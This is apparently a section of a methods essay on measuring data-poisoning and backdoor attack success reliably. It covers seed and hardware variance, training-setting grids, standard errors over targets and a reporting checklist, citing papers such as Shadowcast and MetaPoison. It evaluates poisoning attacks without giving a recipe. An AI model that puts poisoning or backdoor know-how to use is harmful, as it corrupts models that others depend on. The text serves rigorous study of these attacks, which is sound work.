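Poisoning researchers can borrow methods from work on ordinary machine-learning benchmarks. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much different sources of chance affect performance on five tasks, including image classification and language understanding. They varied one source at a time with 200 seeds and kept the others fixed. They also ran 200 trainings with every seed fixed to isolate numerical noise. Poisoning researchers could use the same test to separate hardware effects from the effects of the seed.

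Bouthillier and colleagues found that resampling the training and test data caused the most variation. The initial weights usually caused less than half as much variance, about as much as the order of the data did. They warn that these contributions can't be added together because they aren't independent. They measured ordinary performance rather than attack success on a single image, so the proportions may not apply to poisoning.

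They mainly recommend varying as many sources of chance as possible between runs, even with a small budget. They found that this could bring an imperfect estimate closer to the ideal one with 51 times less computation. As with adding targets, this helps because a data split or target shared by every run shifts all the results together, and more runs don't average out that shift.

They extend this advice to the search for training settings. Repeating an automated search from different starting conditions caused about as much variation as changing the initial weights. Even a fixed grid of settings involves arbitrary choices, such as whether the learning rate changes in steps of two or ten, so they shifted the grid's limits by small random amounts and searched again.

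Someone comparing attacks usually doesn't have a distribution of training settings to sample from. Seeds come from a random number generator, but the experimenter picks the optimizers and learning rates in a grid. Suppose an attack works in 90% of runs with SGD and 30% with Adam. A grid with three SGD settings and one Adam setting gives an average of 75%, while a grid with one SGD setting and three Adam settings gives 45%. Neither average estimates the success rate outside its grid. Dividing the standard deviation across the four settings by the square root of four wouldn't give a valid standard error, because the settings weren't sampled at random.

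As with the hedged objective, the average over settings becomes meaningful once the researcher assigns a probability to each setting. The researcher could also draw a setting at random from this distribution for each new target, and the binomial formula would then cover the variation from targets, settings and seeds together. This estimates the overall risk well but gives less information about which setting matters. To find that out, it is better to test every setting on the same targets and report each setting's result separately, with an error calculated over targets.

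These methods work only if papers report the training settings. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 13 attacks and defences for the kind of federated learning they study. Neither the paper nor the code named the optimizer for four of them, and the learning rate was missing for three. The learning rates they found ranged from 0.001 to 0.1.

### What to report

No one seems to have systematically counted how many seeds poisoning papers use. Schwarzschild and colleagues collected trial counts from three earlier papers, which ran 30, 50 and 10 trials. At a success rate of 50%, those counts give standard errors of 9, 7 and 16 percentage points, even if every trial was independent.

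Reporting rules exist, at least on paper. *Shadowcast* (2024), a paper on poisoning models that process both images and text, includes a conference checklist that asks researchers to state which factors their error bars capture and how they calculated them. The paper's answer is that its results have error bars, which by itself doesn't identify the factors. For poisoning experiments, a more specific list would be:

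- The number of targets, poisoned datasets and retraining runs per dataset. Without these numbers, a reader may take 80 runs for 80 independent trials when they are worth about 15.
- A standard error calculated over targets, or over trained models for a backdoor. Lelle's 180 prompts would otherwise suggest an error of 3.5 points instead of 12.5.
- The result for every target and run, in a file if necessary. The 25% and 36% on MobileNetV2 are hard to reconcile without it.
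- An upper bound when all trials succeed or all fail, based on the number of independent targets. Both 0.00 and 5.00 points are misleading errors in that case.
- The success rate of victims trained on clean data with the same settings, so that naturally confusing targets don't count in the attack's favour.
- Which targets the researchers used for tuning. Picking the best of ten variants on the reported targets can add 18 points.
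- All training settings, with a separate result for each combination tested. An average over a grid needs a stated distribution, or it can be 75% or 45% for the same attack.

Researchers with little compute should first test as many different targets as they can, with one retraining run each, and report the number of successes. None of these targets should have been used for tuning. With the variances above, 20 targets with one run each give a standard error of 10.5 points, compared with 12.3 points for ten targets with eight runs each, and need a quarter of the retraining. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), a paper on defences, uses this design in 20 trials, each with a newly drawn target, a separate attack and a separate victim. Next, researchers should train a few clean victims, which can be reused for all the targets, and then do a second run on each target to see how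 often the seed changes the outcome. If making the poisons takes far longer than training a victim, as with MetaPoison, they should make fewer sets and retrain more often on each.
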